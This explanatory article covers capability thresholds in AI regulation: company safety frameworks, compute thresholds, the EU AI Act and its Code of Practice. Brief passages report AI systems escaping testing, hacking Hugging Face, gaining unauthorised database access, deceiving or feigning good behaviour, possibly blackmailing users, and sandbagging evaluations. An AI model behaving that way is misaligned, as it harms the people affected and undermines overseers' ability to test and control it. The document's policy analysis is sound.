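# Capability thresholds in AI law and international agreements

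## What is a capability threshold?

A capability threshold is a stated level of ability in an AI model at which a duty, safeguard or prohibition begins to apply. Many capability thresholds concern weapons. For example, a company might promise that once its model can give real help to someone trying to build a biological weapon, it will not release the model without strong protections against misuse and theft. AI companies began publishing such promises in 2023. The European Union, California and New York have since adopted rules that draw on them, and several proposed international agreements would also tie obligations to thresholds.

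The models in question are general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. A developer trains such a model on enormous quantities of text and other data, and the same model can then write software, explain virology or look for security flaws. The developer learns how good it is at any of these mostly by testing it. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) point out in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* that many of these abilities are also dual-use, so a model that helps scientists develop medicines might help terrorists develop toxins. A rule about dangerous models therefore needs to specify a quantity to measure and the level that triggers action.

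### Capability, compute and risk

Koessler and colleagues distinguish three quantities that a threshold can be set on: what a model can do, how much computation was used to train it, and how much harm it is likely to cause. These can differ widely, for example when a model can help someone make a biological weapon.

The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July has a capability threshold for models that can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to obtain and use chemical or biological weapons with serious potential for catastrophe. A separate threshold covers new kinds of weapon. A model reaches it if it can replace the few world-leading specialists whom a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit. Both thresholds describe what a certain kind of person could do with the model, but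 neither includes an estimate of how many such people exist or how many would try.

A compute threshold is an amount of training computation at which a legal status or duty begins to apply. It is measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP, each of which is one arithmetic step. The EU AI Act uses 10^25 FLOP (ten million billion billion steps) to identify general-purpose models that may pose what it calls systemic risk. Lawmakers use compute as a proxy for risk because it is easy to measure, models trained with more of it have tended to be more capable, and more capable models can do more harm. But compute doesn't measure what a model can do in a particular field such as biology, so a model trained with 10^25 FLOP to generate video might be of no use to a bioterrorist.

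A risk threshold is a stated level of expected harm, combining probability and severity, above which a company or regulator considers a risk unacceptable. Other industries have had risk thresholds for decades. Koessler and colleagues note that in US aviation, the chance of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. British nuclear regulators consider the risk of death to a member of the public unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant-year and broadly acceptable below one in a million.

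For the misuse of AI, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, write the expected harm from one route of attack as a product:

E[H] = N × P × h

Here N is the number of attempts in a year, P is the chance that an attempt succeeds, and h is the harm from each success. The harm that AI adds is this product with the model available minus the product without it.

As a hypothetical example, suppose that ten groups a year try to make a certain pathogen, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of succeeding, and that a success would kill 100,000 people. The expected harm is 100 deaths a year. A model that doubles every group's chance of success adds another 100. If the developer screens its customers and only one of the ten groups gets access, the model adds only 10 expected deaths a year, even though its capabilities are unchanged.

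*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes capabilities as sources of risk, not risks in themselves. Risk also depends on who wants to do harm, who can access the model, and how well prepared everyone else is. Numerical limits are hard to set. When Anterola and colleagues applied their method to biological weapons, they found the evidence too thin to support one. Company policies typically lack the explicit quantitative risk thresholds common in aviation and nuclear power, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026).

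Actual documents do not separate the three terms this neatly. OpenAI's 2023 policy used the name "risk thresholds" for levels of capability. Google DeepMind's threshold for biological and similar weapons, as reproduced in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), is a hybrid. It applies when a model gives low- to medium-resourced actors enough "uplift" (help beyond what they would otherwise have) to produce additional expected harm "at severe scale". Google's cybersecurity threshold has similar wording, while OpenAI's describes only what the model can do. Anterola and colleagues observe that the same model could therefore reach OpenAI's "High" level without yet reaching Google's.

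Help is the difference between how someone fares with the model and without it, so a threshold about help needs a baseline. The companies have picked different ones. OpenAI compares the model with the tools available in 2021. Google DeepMind compares it with a world that has no generative AI. Anthropic's threshold for new weapons suggests a baseline in which the best AI models are those of 2023.

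### Coverage and triggers

Thresholds serve two purposes in a rule. A coverage threshold determines which companies or models the rule applies to, and a trigger threshold determines what a covered company must do and when. US law on children's products has both. It applies to products for children aged 12 and under (the coverage threshold) and forbids more than 100 parts per million of lead in any part a child can reach (the trigger threshold). Laboratories can test whether a product meets the lead limit.

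The lead limit is one of several comparisons that *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) offered to California's governor. The report defines a threshold as a simple decision rule that compares some quantity with a set value and puts whoever exceeds it under more scrutiny, which is really a definition of a coverage threshold. Under US federal labour law, businesses with less than $500,000 in annual gross revenue fall below such a threshold and are exempt from record-keeping duties. Under financial law, banks with $250 billion or more in assets get closer attention from the Federal Reserve. Most risks vary continuously, so any such line is somewhat arbitrary for those just on either side of it.

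AI rules have so far mostly used computing power, revenue or spending to determine what they cover. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes these measures as more common in regulation than scores on capability tests. This is partly because a developer can estimate training compute before training starts, since it has to budget for it. Test results come only once there is a model to test, and the effects on society only after release. Bommasani and colleagues point out that this timing limits what a rule can demand, because a developer can hardly follow special practices for its training data if it learns only after the model is in use that the rule applied to it.

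Trigger thresholds depend on what a model can do. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two levels of them, High and Critical. When a model reaches High, OpenAI promises not to deploy it until the company has sufficiently minimised the associated risks. Critical calls for safeguards while the model is still under development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra was the first model it had placed at Critical for cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, Astra can find previously unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. The framework already applied to OpenAI before that finding, but the finding changed what the framework required.

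Koessler and colleagues recommend using compute thresholds as an initial filter to identify models that deserve a closer look, and capability thresholds as the key trigger for further safety measures. They think risk would be the ideal trigger if anyone could estimate it reliably. Since nobody can yet, they suggest using risk thresholds mainly to help decide where to set capability thresholds.

### From company policy to law

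Trigger thresholds first appeared in safety frameworks, which are documents in which developers publish their capability thresholds and what they will do when a model reaches them. To find out whether a model has reached a threshold, the developer runs dangerous-capability evaluations, which test whether the model can do, or help a person do, something that could cause severe harm. Some evaluations compare the model's answers to written questions with experts' answers. Others give the model a practical task, or measure how much further novices get with the model than without it. Anthropic evaluated Claude 3.7 Sonnet by running trials with novices, testing whether the model could automate work involved in acquiring a pathogen, and scoring it on LAB-Bench, a public set of biology problems.

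METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea of such frameworks in 2023, and Anthropic published the first one that September. Anthropic (2026) describes the principle behind it as an "if-then" commitment: if a model exceeds a certain level of capability, the company should introduce a new, stricter set of safeguards. The writer Holden Karnofsky, who later led work on Anthropic's policy, set out the general form of these commitments. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) recounts his view that companies could produce a prototype for later regulation by adopting them voluntarily.

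OpenAI issued the first version of its framework on 18 December 2023, according to the entry *OpenAI Preparedness Framework (Beta)* in AGORA, a database of AI policy documents. Google DeepMind followed in 2024, and in May of that year sixteen companies promised at a summit in Seoul to publish frameworks. By December 2025 twelve companies had done so. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counts nine of the twelve frameworks as containing capability thresholds. The most common subjects were biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research.

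In June 2024, Koessler and colleagues wrote that regulators had not yet used capability thresholds. Regulators began using them within about eighteen months. The EU's Code of Practice, which explains how developers can meet their duties under the AI Act, asks signatories to define measurable tiers of risk in terms of model capabilities. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework describing, among other things, how they set and assess thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk. New York's RAISE Act also requires safety frameworks. Both the Code and SB 53 require developers to describe their thresholds but largely let them choose where to set them.

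Legal requirements now influence company frameworks as well. In May 2026, OpenAI published a second document, its Frontier Governance Framework, to explain how its practices align with the Californian and European requirements (OpenAI, 2026). Companies have also kept changing their voluntary frameworks, which, unlike statutes, they can amend on their own. Anthropic's February 2026 version separated what the company will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It also removed an implied promise to pause development if the company could not keep risks acceptable. Williams and Freund examine this change at length in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* and add that the promise had always included an escape clause.

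### From harm to duty

Every rule that uses a capability threshold, whether a company or a legislature wrote it, has the same five parts: a harm to prevent, a capability that could lead to it, a test for that capability, a result that counts as crossing the threshold, and a duty that then applies. The following sections examine these parts.

Drafters of a capability threshold begin with a harm they want to prevent, such as a small group deliberately starting an epidemic. To work out how a model could contribute, they trace the steps from intention to harm (acquiring the pathogen, producing enough of it, and spreading it) and identify which ones stop people today. If the obstacle is expertise, the capability of concern is supplying that expertise. Google DeepMind describes its thresholds this way, as the minimal set of capabilities a model would need to cause severe harm by a given path.

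The next step is to test the model. Evaluators cannot ask volunteers to build a weapon and count how many succeed, so they have to use a substitute, such as a virology exam or a harmless laboratory procedure that requires similar skills. Someone then has to judge whether the result places the model above the threshold. The score seldom settles this by itself, because it is a percentage of questions answered correctly, while the threshold is defined in terms of "significant" help to a person with a science degree.

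The last part of a capability threshold is the duty that applies when a model reaches it. At the lower of Anthropic's two weapons thresholds, the company's duties include blocking dangerous exchanges with automatic filters, controlling who may use the model without those filters, and protecting the model from theft. A law might instead require the developer to report to a regulator, with a fine for failing to do so.

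A compute threshold replaces the test and its result with a count of operations. Drafters then rely on a general link between computation and ability instead of evidence about the particular model. An international agreement adds a verification step, because the government that owes the duty and the government that wants proof of compliance may be rivals, and the second must be able to check the result without relying on the first one's word.

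## Why base AI rules on what models can do?

Safety law often begins with what a product is for. Drug regulators, for example, approve a medicine for particular illnesses. The European Union's AI Act began similarly. Meyers, Schnurr and Larouche (2025), in *The AI Act and Technological Neutrality*, explain that the original design dealt with AI systems in particular contexts and made each system's supplier chiefly responsible. After ChatGPT appeared during the negotiations, legislators added separate rules for general-purpose models.

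A general-purpose model has no single use to regulate. A hospital might use it to summarise patients' notes while a student uses it to learn chemistry, and no legislator could list every use in advance. No customer would declare the uses that worry governments most, either. If a model can guide a novice through making a pathogen, every product that uses the model may have that ability unless someone blocks it. The developer is best placed to do this because it can test the model and add protections before anyone else has access.

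### The evidence dilemma

Governments usually regulate a danger after it has hurt people. For the worst harms from AI, that may be too late. Bommasani and colleagues call this an "evidence dilemma", a term they take from an international scientific review by 96 experts. A government that acts early, on weak evidence, may impose safeguards that turn out to be useless or unnecessary. If it waits for strong evidence, it may have no time left to prepare, especially if capabilities improve suddenly.

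The dilemma is less severe for harms that are already common, such as scams and biased decisions. In mid-2025, Bommasani and colleagues distinguished these from AI-enabled biological attacks, hacking and loss of human control, for which the evidence was growing but incomplete. Some experts thought society-wide harm was decades away, while others thought it could come within months. Bommasani and colleagues argue that policy can rest on evidence without waiting for the harm itself, just as people can predict that a nuclear weapon would do terrible damage without seeing one explode.

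The evidence can also change faster than legislatures can act. In February 2025, Anthropic reported a substantial probability that its next model would need stronger protections against weapons misuse. In May it added those protections to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model needed them. By November 2026, *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) could describe some formerly hypothetical risks as documented. Models had found and exploited previously unknown software flaws and gained unauthorised access to outside databases.

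A capability threshold lets legislators adopt a rule while the evidence of danger is weak, but require costly safeguards only once a test gives stronger evidence. Until then, developers pay mainly for testing, which also produces information that legislators would otherwise lack. In 2024 the AI publication Transformer described a proposal along these lines, in which a group of researchers called for a blueprint that would match policy responses to possible conditions, including specific capabilities and demonstrated harms.

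Part of the dilemma remains because someone has to choose the threshold while the evidence is still weak. According to the *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025), it was unclear which thresholds would be appropriate or how to set them. Test results are also often inconclusive. Anthropic, for example, acted on Opus 4 without having shown that the model was dangerous. A law has to specify whether the duty begins despite such doubt or only after the danger has been clearly shown.

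### Sparing small developers

Testing for dangerous capabilities is slow and expensive. If a law required it for every new model, startups would have to pay for thousands of tests on models that almost certainly pose no such danger. *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, an autumn 2024 article in Transformer, defends the arrangement Koessler and colleagues recommend, in which regulators use compute to choose which models to test, then use the results to choose which to restrict. If one generation of models proved harmless, regulators could raise the compute threshold before the next.

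Compute thresholds put the duties on companies that can afford them. CSET's *Regulating the AI Frontier* notes that the models that use the most compute cost tens or hundreds of millions of dollars to train. But this approach works only while the most dangerous models are also the most expensive. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) links that condition to a period when developers improved models mainly by scaling up training, which let regulators follow progress by tracking chips and energy.

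Compute thresholds also go out of date. On 30 November 2026 David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, criticised a proposed safety threshold of 10^25 FLOP, warning that it could burden smaller developers and so help better-funded ones (EconoTimes, *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*). Leading models now use about 10^27 FLOP, a hundred times the proposed threshold. Legislators could answer this objection by raising the threshold, since it concerns only the level, but the rules would then miss smaller models that turn out to be dangerous.

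### The if-then argument

People disagree enormously about how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe. Holden Karnofsky's answer, in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), is that they can still agree on what to do if a dangerous capability appears. Spelled out, the argument needs four premises:

1. If a model had capability X, severe harm would become much more likely without safeguards Y.
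2. In that case, Y would be worth its cost.
3. Developers or regulators can tell whether a model has X, or is close to it, before the harm happens.
4. Developers can have Y ready in time, or will hold the model back until they do.

If all four premises are true, it makes sense to commit now to introducing Y if X appears. None of them depends on when X will appear. Someone who expects X next year will expect the commitment to bring in safeguards soon, while someone who thinks X is fifty years away will expect the commitment to require little more than tests.

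Suppose, hypothetically, that safeguards cost $100 million and tests cost $2 million. If a model has the capability, the safeguards prevent $1 billion of expected harm. Let p be the probability that the model has it. Requiring safeguards in every case then has an expected net benefit, in millions of dollars, of:

1,000p − 100

Requiring them only when a test finds the capability has an expected net benefit of:

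p(1,000 − 100) − 2 = 900p − 2

A worried person who puts p at 80% would support either rule. A sceptic who puts p at 1% would reject the first, which has an expected loss of $90 million, but accept the second, which has an expected gain of $7 million. But anyone who puts p below about 0.2% would consider even the tests a waste of money.

The calculation also assumes that the test is always right, which is the argument's weakest point. Karnofsky's main example is a model that can advise a malicious person on making a chemical, biological or nuclear weapon. This person has a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months to spend, but no relevant expertise. A model reaches the threshold if its advice would give them a substantial chance, such as more than 10%, of producing and releasing a catastrophic weapon. The developer may then deploy the model only where even determined users would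 reliably fail to get such advice. The developer must also protect the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from terrorists. If it can do neither, it should not deploy the model or even store it.

Evaluators cannot directly test whether a model has reached a capability threshold, so they mostly use easier tasks, such as biology questions. A model that does badly on them is probably far from the threshold, but one that does well may or may not have reached it. People who disagree about the probability of catastrophe will therefore also disagree about what a good score means. Those who are worried will say that the model has reached the threshold, while sceptics will answer that it memorised similar questions or that real laboratory work is much harder.

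They can reduce this problem by agreeing beforehand on which tests to use, which results count and who decides. Karnofsky also suggests a buffer, so that safeguards apply when a model seems to be getting close to a dangerous capability. But a wide buffer gives the sceptic less reason to accept the deal, because it requires expensive safeguards for models the sceptic considers harmless, while a narrow one leaves the worried person at risk from dangers the tests miss. Karnofsky concedes that it will probably never be possible to rule out a dangerous capability completely, and that no version will be cautious enough for some people who consider the risks huge and imminent.

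People may also change their minds about a condition once it arrives. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes commitments someone might have written in 2020, such as a promise to pause if AI appeared to deceive people or to feign good behaviour. Models have since done such things, and no general pause followed. Nobody had made that promise, so the example is weak evidence about real commitments. But Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, says in *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* that each of the three leading developers has abandoned or worked around real safety commitments in the past two years. Karnofsky himself expected voluntary promises to be insufficient in the long run.

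Some conditions are too vague to test. Several proposals would pause recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve the process that produces better AI systems. Lorica (2026), in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, objects that a pause would first need a definition of what it covers. He asks whether it would apply to a company that used a coding agent to improve its training software, or to one that let an agent run experiments and pick the best results. AI companies already use AI throughout their research, so a broad definition could prohibit ordinary work, while a narrow one could miss what people fear. Lorica thinks it is more practical to require companies to evaluate internal models before using them to build their successors, although he asks who would set the criteria.

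Governments may intervene even without an agreed condition for doing so. In *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), ARI says that the Trump administration regularly blocks the release of frontier models on criteria it has not specified. A developer in that position cannot know in advance which safeguards would be enough, whereas even an imperfect threshold would give it something to prepare for.

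### Regulating companies

Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, propose regulating large AI developers regardless of which models they build. For example, they suggest covering any company that spends more than $1 billion a year on research and development of advanced, general-purpose AI. They count between five and ten American firms at the frontier.

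They compare AI companies with banks. A drug rarely becomes more dangerous because of something its manufacturer does after it leaves the factory, but a failure inside a bank can make a safe financial product risky overnight. Much of the danger from an AI company could likewise come from its conduct. It might let a foreign government steal a valuable algorithm, fail to notice a saboteur on its staff, or quietly abolish an internal safety check. It might also combine two models that are less dangerous apart, such as a skilled autonomous agent that knows little about biological weapons and a weaker model that knows a lot. A rule about individual models could miss all of these dangers.

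Companies are also easier to identify than models. Developers constantly adjust models and connect them to other software, so it is hard to say when a modified model counts as "new" and needs fresh tests. Compute is a poor guide because developers have an incentive to use less of it. Hyperdimensional's *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective* contrasts this with company size, which firms generally want to increase.

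Ball and Ramakrishnan's most serious objection to capability thresholds is that they give companies a reason not to investigate whether their models are dangerous. If a law covers only companies whose models have dangerous properties, a company that looks for those properties risks bringing regulation on itself. Less investigation would be particularly harmful now, when the public depends on AI companies for much of what it knows about the risks.

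The objection is strong against using capability to decide who is covered, but weaker against using it to decide what a covered company must do, because the law can require that company to run tests even if it expects to find nothing. Some of the bad incentive would remain, since a company that faces expensive safeguards after a high score has a reason to test less thoroughly. But regulating companies still requires judgements about capability. Ball and Ramakrishnan themselves suggest that covered developers might have to disclose major new capabilities, or bring in independent auditors before especially risky decisions, and someone has to decide which capabilities are major and which decisions are risky.

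A spending threshold has two other problems. A developer might divide its spending among several companies to stay below the threshold, although courts and bank regulators already know how to deal with similar tricks. The harder problem is that dangerous capabilities may spread to developers far behind the frontier, who spend much less than $1 billion. Ball and Ramakrishnan say they have no very good answer to this. A capability threshold would at least apply to these developers' models in principle, if anyone tested them.

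The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, which backs AI startups and so has an interest in the outcome, favours using revenue to decide which companies the rules cover in *To Help AI Startups Compete, Use Revenue-Based Thresholds*. A revenue threshold would exempt most startups, but a well-funded company can train a powerful model before it earns anything. According to Lawfare (2026), the US executive branch is considering a self-regulatory organisation whose rules would legally bind all frontier developers.

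### Regulating uses

Others would leave model development alone and regulate harmful uses. A simple algorithm that decides who gets a public service can do much more damage than a far more powerful model. Tech Policy Press' *Bigger Might Not Be Better* attributes a model's risks to its design, purpose and deployment context, and cites harm from low-compute algorithms in education and government. Regulators of medicine, banking and employment already know their fields and have legal powers. Lorica prefers regulating uses by default. Koonin, writing for the Hoover Institution in June 2026, considers this broadly feasible and already under way, but thinks limits on frontier development would be unusually hard to verify.

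MINT Lab (2026) reports that Jai Ramaswamy and Matt Perault of Andreessen Horowitz want policymakers to protect innovation by regulating harmful uses of AI instead of its development. They also say open-source developers should not be liable when other people misuse their models.

Regulating how AI is used works well when the user is an identifiable organisation with a reason to obey the law, such as a bank that uses AI to assess loans, but badly against a terrorist who is already breaking the law by trying to build a weapon. It also doesn't suit dangers that arise in training. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that a model might deceive or blackmail its own users, who have little chance of detecting the problem beforehand.

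Regulating uses may not be less burdensome either. Ball and Ramakrishnan examine HB 1709, a 2025 Texas bill that would have required risk plans and impact assessments for AI that materially affected people's access to jobs, insurance and other services. On their reading, an employer that advertised a vacancy on social media might have needed an assessment, because the platform's algorithm decides who sees the post. They chose an especially broad bill, and other use-based laws might be less burdensome, but their example shows how quickly duties can multiply when a law applies to every business that uses a general-purpose technology.

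### Liability and incidents

Liability would make companies pay for harm that they carelessly cause. Legislators would not have to choose a threshold, and developers, which know their models best, could decide which precautions were worthwhile. California came close to using this approach for catastrophic risks with SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in September 2024. The bill would have required developers to take reasonable care to avoid mass casualties or more than $500 million in damage, and the state's attorney general could have sought damages from those that failed to. Legislators passed SB 53 the following year after trading away liability provisions (Winshell, 2025, *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*).

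Liability works worst for the largest harms. A company cannot pay out more than it has, so once the potential damages exceed its assets, the prospect of a bigger disaster gives it no further financial reason to be careful. Mandatory insurance could help, but Lorica doubts that insurers could price risks with so little history. He also expects it to be hard to distinguish a fault in the model from a mistake by the business that deployed it.

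Thresholds could make liability easier to apply. A court deciding whether a developer took reasonable care could ask whether the developer had kept to its own published threshold. California's SB 813 takes a related approach by creating a voluntary system of government-approved auditors. *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026) explains that an audit under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" liability if someone later sues the company.

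Incident-based rules would instead have developers report serious failures, so that regulators could learn from them and tighten the rules. These reports would describe what models have actually done, and could reveal dangers that nobody thought to test for. Bommasani and colleagues recommend such reporting partly because no safety policy will prevent every serious harm. Meyers and colleagues want companies across industries to share information about incidents, since the company that notices a failure may not be the one that can fix it.

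Incidents can also change minds quickly. In August 2026, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had opposed, after its own models escaped from testing and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). The next month, according to Moses, the governor ordered state agencies to prepare recommendations on wider incident reporting, independent verification and emergency shutdown of models.

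A series of limited hacking incidents may well give warning of something worse, but an engineered pandemic might come without warning because the first serious incident could be the catastrophe. Similarly, Karnofsky thinks the if-then commitments he proposes suit a small number of sudden, preventable disasters. For harms that build up through many smaller incidents, he thinks it may be better to watch for trouble and react.

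## How does the EU AI Act turn capability into a legal category?

The European Union's AI Act uses capability to decide which models fall under its strictest rules for general-purpose AI. Ball and Ramakrishnan's objection applies here, because a company might avoid coverage by never testing for dangerous capabilities. The drafters addressed much of this problem by adding a compute threshold. A developer that uses enough compute to train a model comes under the strictest rules whether or not it has tested the model, and must then argue for an exemption if it wants one.

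All developers of general-purpose models on the EU market have some duties, such as publishing a summary of their training data. Stricter rules cover only what the Act calls general-purpose AI models with systemic risk. The European Commission, the EU's executive, enforces them through its AI Office.

### Capability as the legal test

Article 3 of the Act defines high-impact capabilities as those that "match or exceed the capabilities recorded in ...". Systemic risk is a risk specific to these capabilities that has a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The risk must also be able to spread at scale through the products and services that other companies build on the models.

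Article 51 classifies a general-purpose AI model as having systemic risk if appropriate technical tools, including benchmarks, show that it has high-impact capabilities. The Commission can also designate a model whose capabilities or impact it considers equivalent.

The definition compares a model with other models and requires no evidence that it is dangerous, so the most capable models would qualify even if all of them were harmless. Anthropic's weapons thresholds, in contrast, describe a particular ability, which a model may lack even if it outperforms its rivals. The EU's legislators in effect assumed that new dangers would appear first in the most capable models, and the Act requires providers to look for those dangers once a model is classified.

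The comparison is also vague, because the definition leaves unclear whether a model meets it by matching the most advanced models in biology while lagging far behind them in everything else.

### The presumption at 10^25 FLOP

Because models are hard to compare, Article 51 presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP in total (text on ai-act-law.eu). Under one of the Act's recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before the articles, this total includes fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic training data as well as the main training run.

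If a model's training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP, the presumption puts the burden of proof on the provider, which is the Act's word for the developer. The provider has to show that the model should be left out of the category, and the Commission does not need to show that it matches the most advanced models.

Capability is still the legal test for models trained with less than 10^25 FLOP. If a company trains a small model on the answers of a much larger one and matches the most capable models with a tenth of the usual compute, its model meets the definition and the strict rules apply. But without the presumption, someone first has to notice the model and then demonstrate its capabilities.

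The Commission can designate a model in such cases, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. It must consider the criteria in Annex XIII. Some concern how the provider built the model, such as the amount of training data and the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets). Others concern what the model can do, including its benchmark results, its autonomy and the tools it can use. The annex also covers the model's reach, which is not a capability. A model is presumed to have a high impact on the EU market once it is available to at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU.

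### Notification, contestation and duties

Article 52 requires a provider to notify the Commission within two weeks after its model meets the capability condition, or after the provider learns that it will. The deadline may therefore fall before training has finished.

The provider can attach arguments that, exceptionally, its model's specific characteristics mean it does not present systemic risks. A very large model that only generates video might be an example. If the Commission finds the arguments insufficient, the model stays in the category. If the Commission has designated a model, the provider can ask for a reassessment, but only after six months and with new reasons.

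The early notification deadline makes it harder for a provider to contest the presumption that its model has high-impact capabilities. The best evidence against the presumption comes from testing the finished model, but a provider that notifies on time may have only forecasts of how the model will perform.

Article 55 gives the provider of a model in this category four duties. The provider must evaluate the model, including through adversarial testing (trying to make it misbehave), assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model against theft and misuse. The Star's *AI models with systemic risks given pointers on how to comply* (2025) summarised these duties when the Commission published guidance on them.

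These duties apply once a model is classified and do not depend on any further threshold. The Act does not specify what test result would make a model too dangerous to release, or which safeguards a model with a given ability needs.

### A line that moves

The Act compares each model with the most advanced ones, so the threshold rises whenever a developer produces a better one. In July 2025, the experts who led the drafting of the safety part of the EU's Code of Practice named OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as examples of the most advanced models on the market, in a statement included with the Code's text in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that by September 2026 the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, was testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.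 On a literal reading of the Act, a new model that only matched o3 would no longer have high-impact capabilities.

Because the Act measures capability relative to the most advanced models, its strict rules apply to only a small group of companies. A fixed threshold would cover more companies every year as the same capability became cheaper to produce. But a model that can help someone make a pathogen does not become safer when a better model comes out, so the relative test could release such models from the strict rules just as the dangerous capability became common. The Commission might bring some of them back under those rules by designating them for their impact, but only one model at a time.

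The compute threshold has the opposite problem because it stays fixed until the Commission changes it. Leading models are now trained with far more than 10^25 FLOP, so the presumption also covers models well behind them.

The Code's chairs drafted it on the assumption that only about 5 to 15 providers would have the strict duties, but warned that hundreds of models might pass 10^25 FLOP within a few years. They suggested raising the threshold or giving providers a quick and reliable way to contest the presumption. They said the Commission could also explore thresholds based on other measures, including capability, or announce that it would enforce the duties only for risks specific to frontier models.

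Article 51 requires the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that, by April 2026, experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to do so, but it had not committed to a change. It does not appear to have changed the threshold since.

An outdated compute threshold doesn't change the legal test, but it puts the burden of proof on the wrong companies. A provider that used 3 × 10^25 FLOP and is far behind the leaders must notify the Commission and gather evidence. Unless the Commission decides in its favour, it has to accept duties that the chairs wrote with its largest competitors in mind.

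### The Code's second layer of thresholds

The Code of Practice fills in some of the details that Article 55 leaves open. It is voluntary, but a provider that does not follow it must show that it meets its duties by other adequate means. Signatories must write a safety framework that includes a second kind of capability threshold, which the Code calls a systemic risk tier.

Under Measure 4.1, these measurable tiers must be based on capabilities but may also include the model's tendencies or estimates of risk. At least one tier must be above the level the model has reached.

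Four risks need tiers in every framework:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents
- loss of human control over a model
- large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of large populations or important decision-makers

For any other systemic risk, the provider may use different criteria if tiers are unsuitable.

Measure 1.1 requires the provider to commit in advance to a framework that describes the safeguards each tier would require and estimates when the company will have a model that exceeds the highest tier its models have reached so far. The company has to give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of approving the framework.

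The provider has to justify where it sets the tiers and explain how the tiers keep risk acceptable, but the Code gives no figure for acceptable risk. The provider may also revise the framework if it records what it changed and why. A provider can therefore move a tier it finds inconvenient, although the AI Office will see the change.

A provider can still release a model that reaches a tier if it decides that the risk is acceptable with its safeguards in place. That decision must include a safety margin in case its tests missed something, the model improves later or someone gets around the safeguards. If the risk is not acceptable, Measure 4.2 forbids the provider to proceed until it has fixed the problem.

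The definition in Article 3 is a coverage threshold that changes with the state of the art, while a tier is a trigger threshold and can describe an ability that is dangerous no matter how many other models have it. The tiers are therefore the closest thing in EU law to the thresholds in company policies, and they share a weakness because companies write both.

### What evaluations must show

Appendix 3 of the Code sets standards for the tests behind these decisions. Results should be accurate under the test conditions, which requires enough trials and no test questions in the training data. They should also be a fair guide to what the model would do outside the test, and other researchers should be able to reproduce them.

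Evaluators must seriously try to bring out the model's full ability. At a minimum, they have to match the skill of the people who might misuse it. For example, if the provider is worried that a criminal group could retrain the model to remove its refusals, testing it with only ordinary prompts would not be enough. The methods must also reduce the risk of sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on tests.

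Under the Code, the testing team should have access to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards, along with enough computing power, staff and time. The Code describes at least 20 business days as appropriate for most risks and methods. Qualified outside evaluators must also test the model, unless the provider has searched properly and found none, or the model is no riskier than one the provider has already assessed.

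The appendix repeatedly requires methods that are at least "state of the art". This stops a provider from using a weak test when a better one exists. But even the best available test may not show reliably whether a model has reached a tier, so the safety margin has to cover the remaining uncertainty.

### From training run to release

Suppose a company plans a model called Heron, with 500 billion parameters. It will train Heron on 20 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A common estimate of training compute is six operations per parameter per token:

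6 × (5 × 10^11) × (2 × 10^13) = 6 × 10^25 FLOP

Heron will pass 10^25 FLOP about a sixth of the way through training. The company knows this from its budget, so it must notify the Commission within two weeks of settling the plan. It could contest the classification on the grounds that the leading models use about seventeen times as much compute. But it hopes that better training methods will make up the difference, and it has told investors that Heron will be more than mediocre. It accepts the classification because it can hardly tell the Commission something different.

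The company must approve its framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission and at least two weeks before release. For biological weapons, the company sets a tier based on an experiment with science graduates who have little laboratory experience. Heron will reach the tier if participants who use it complete a harmless stand-in for a dangerous procedure at least twice as often as participants with only the internet.

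During training, the company runs quick automated tests each time compute doubles. Halfway through, Heron's biology scores jump, so the Code requires a broader or deeper assessment. The Code also requires a full assessment before release, regardless of the earlier scores.

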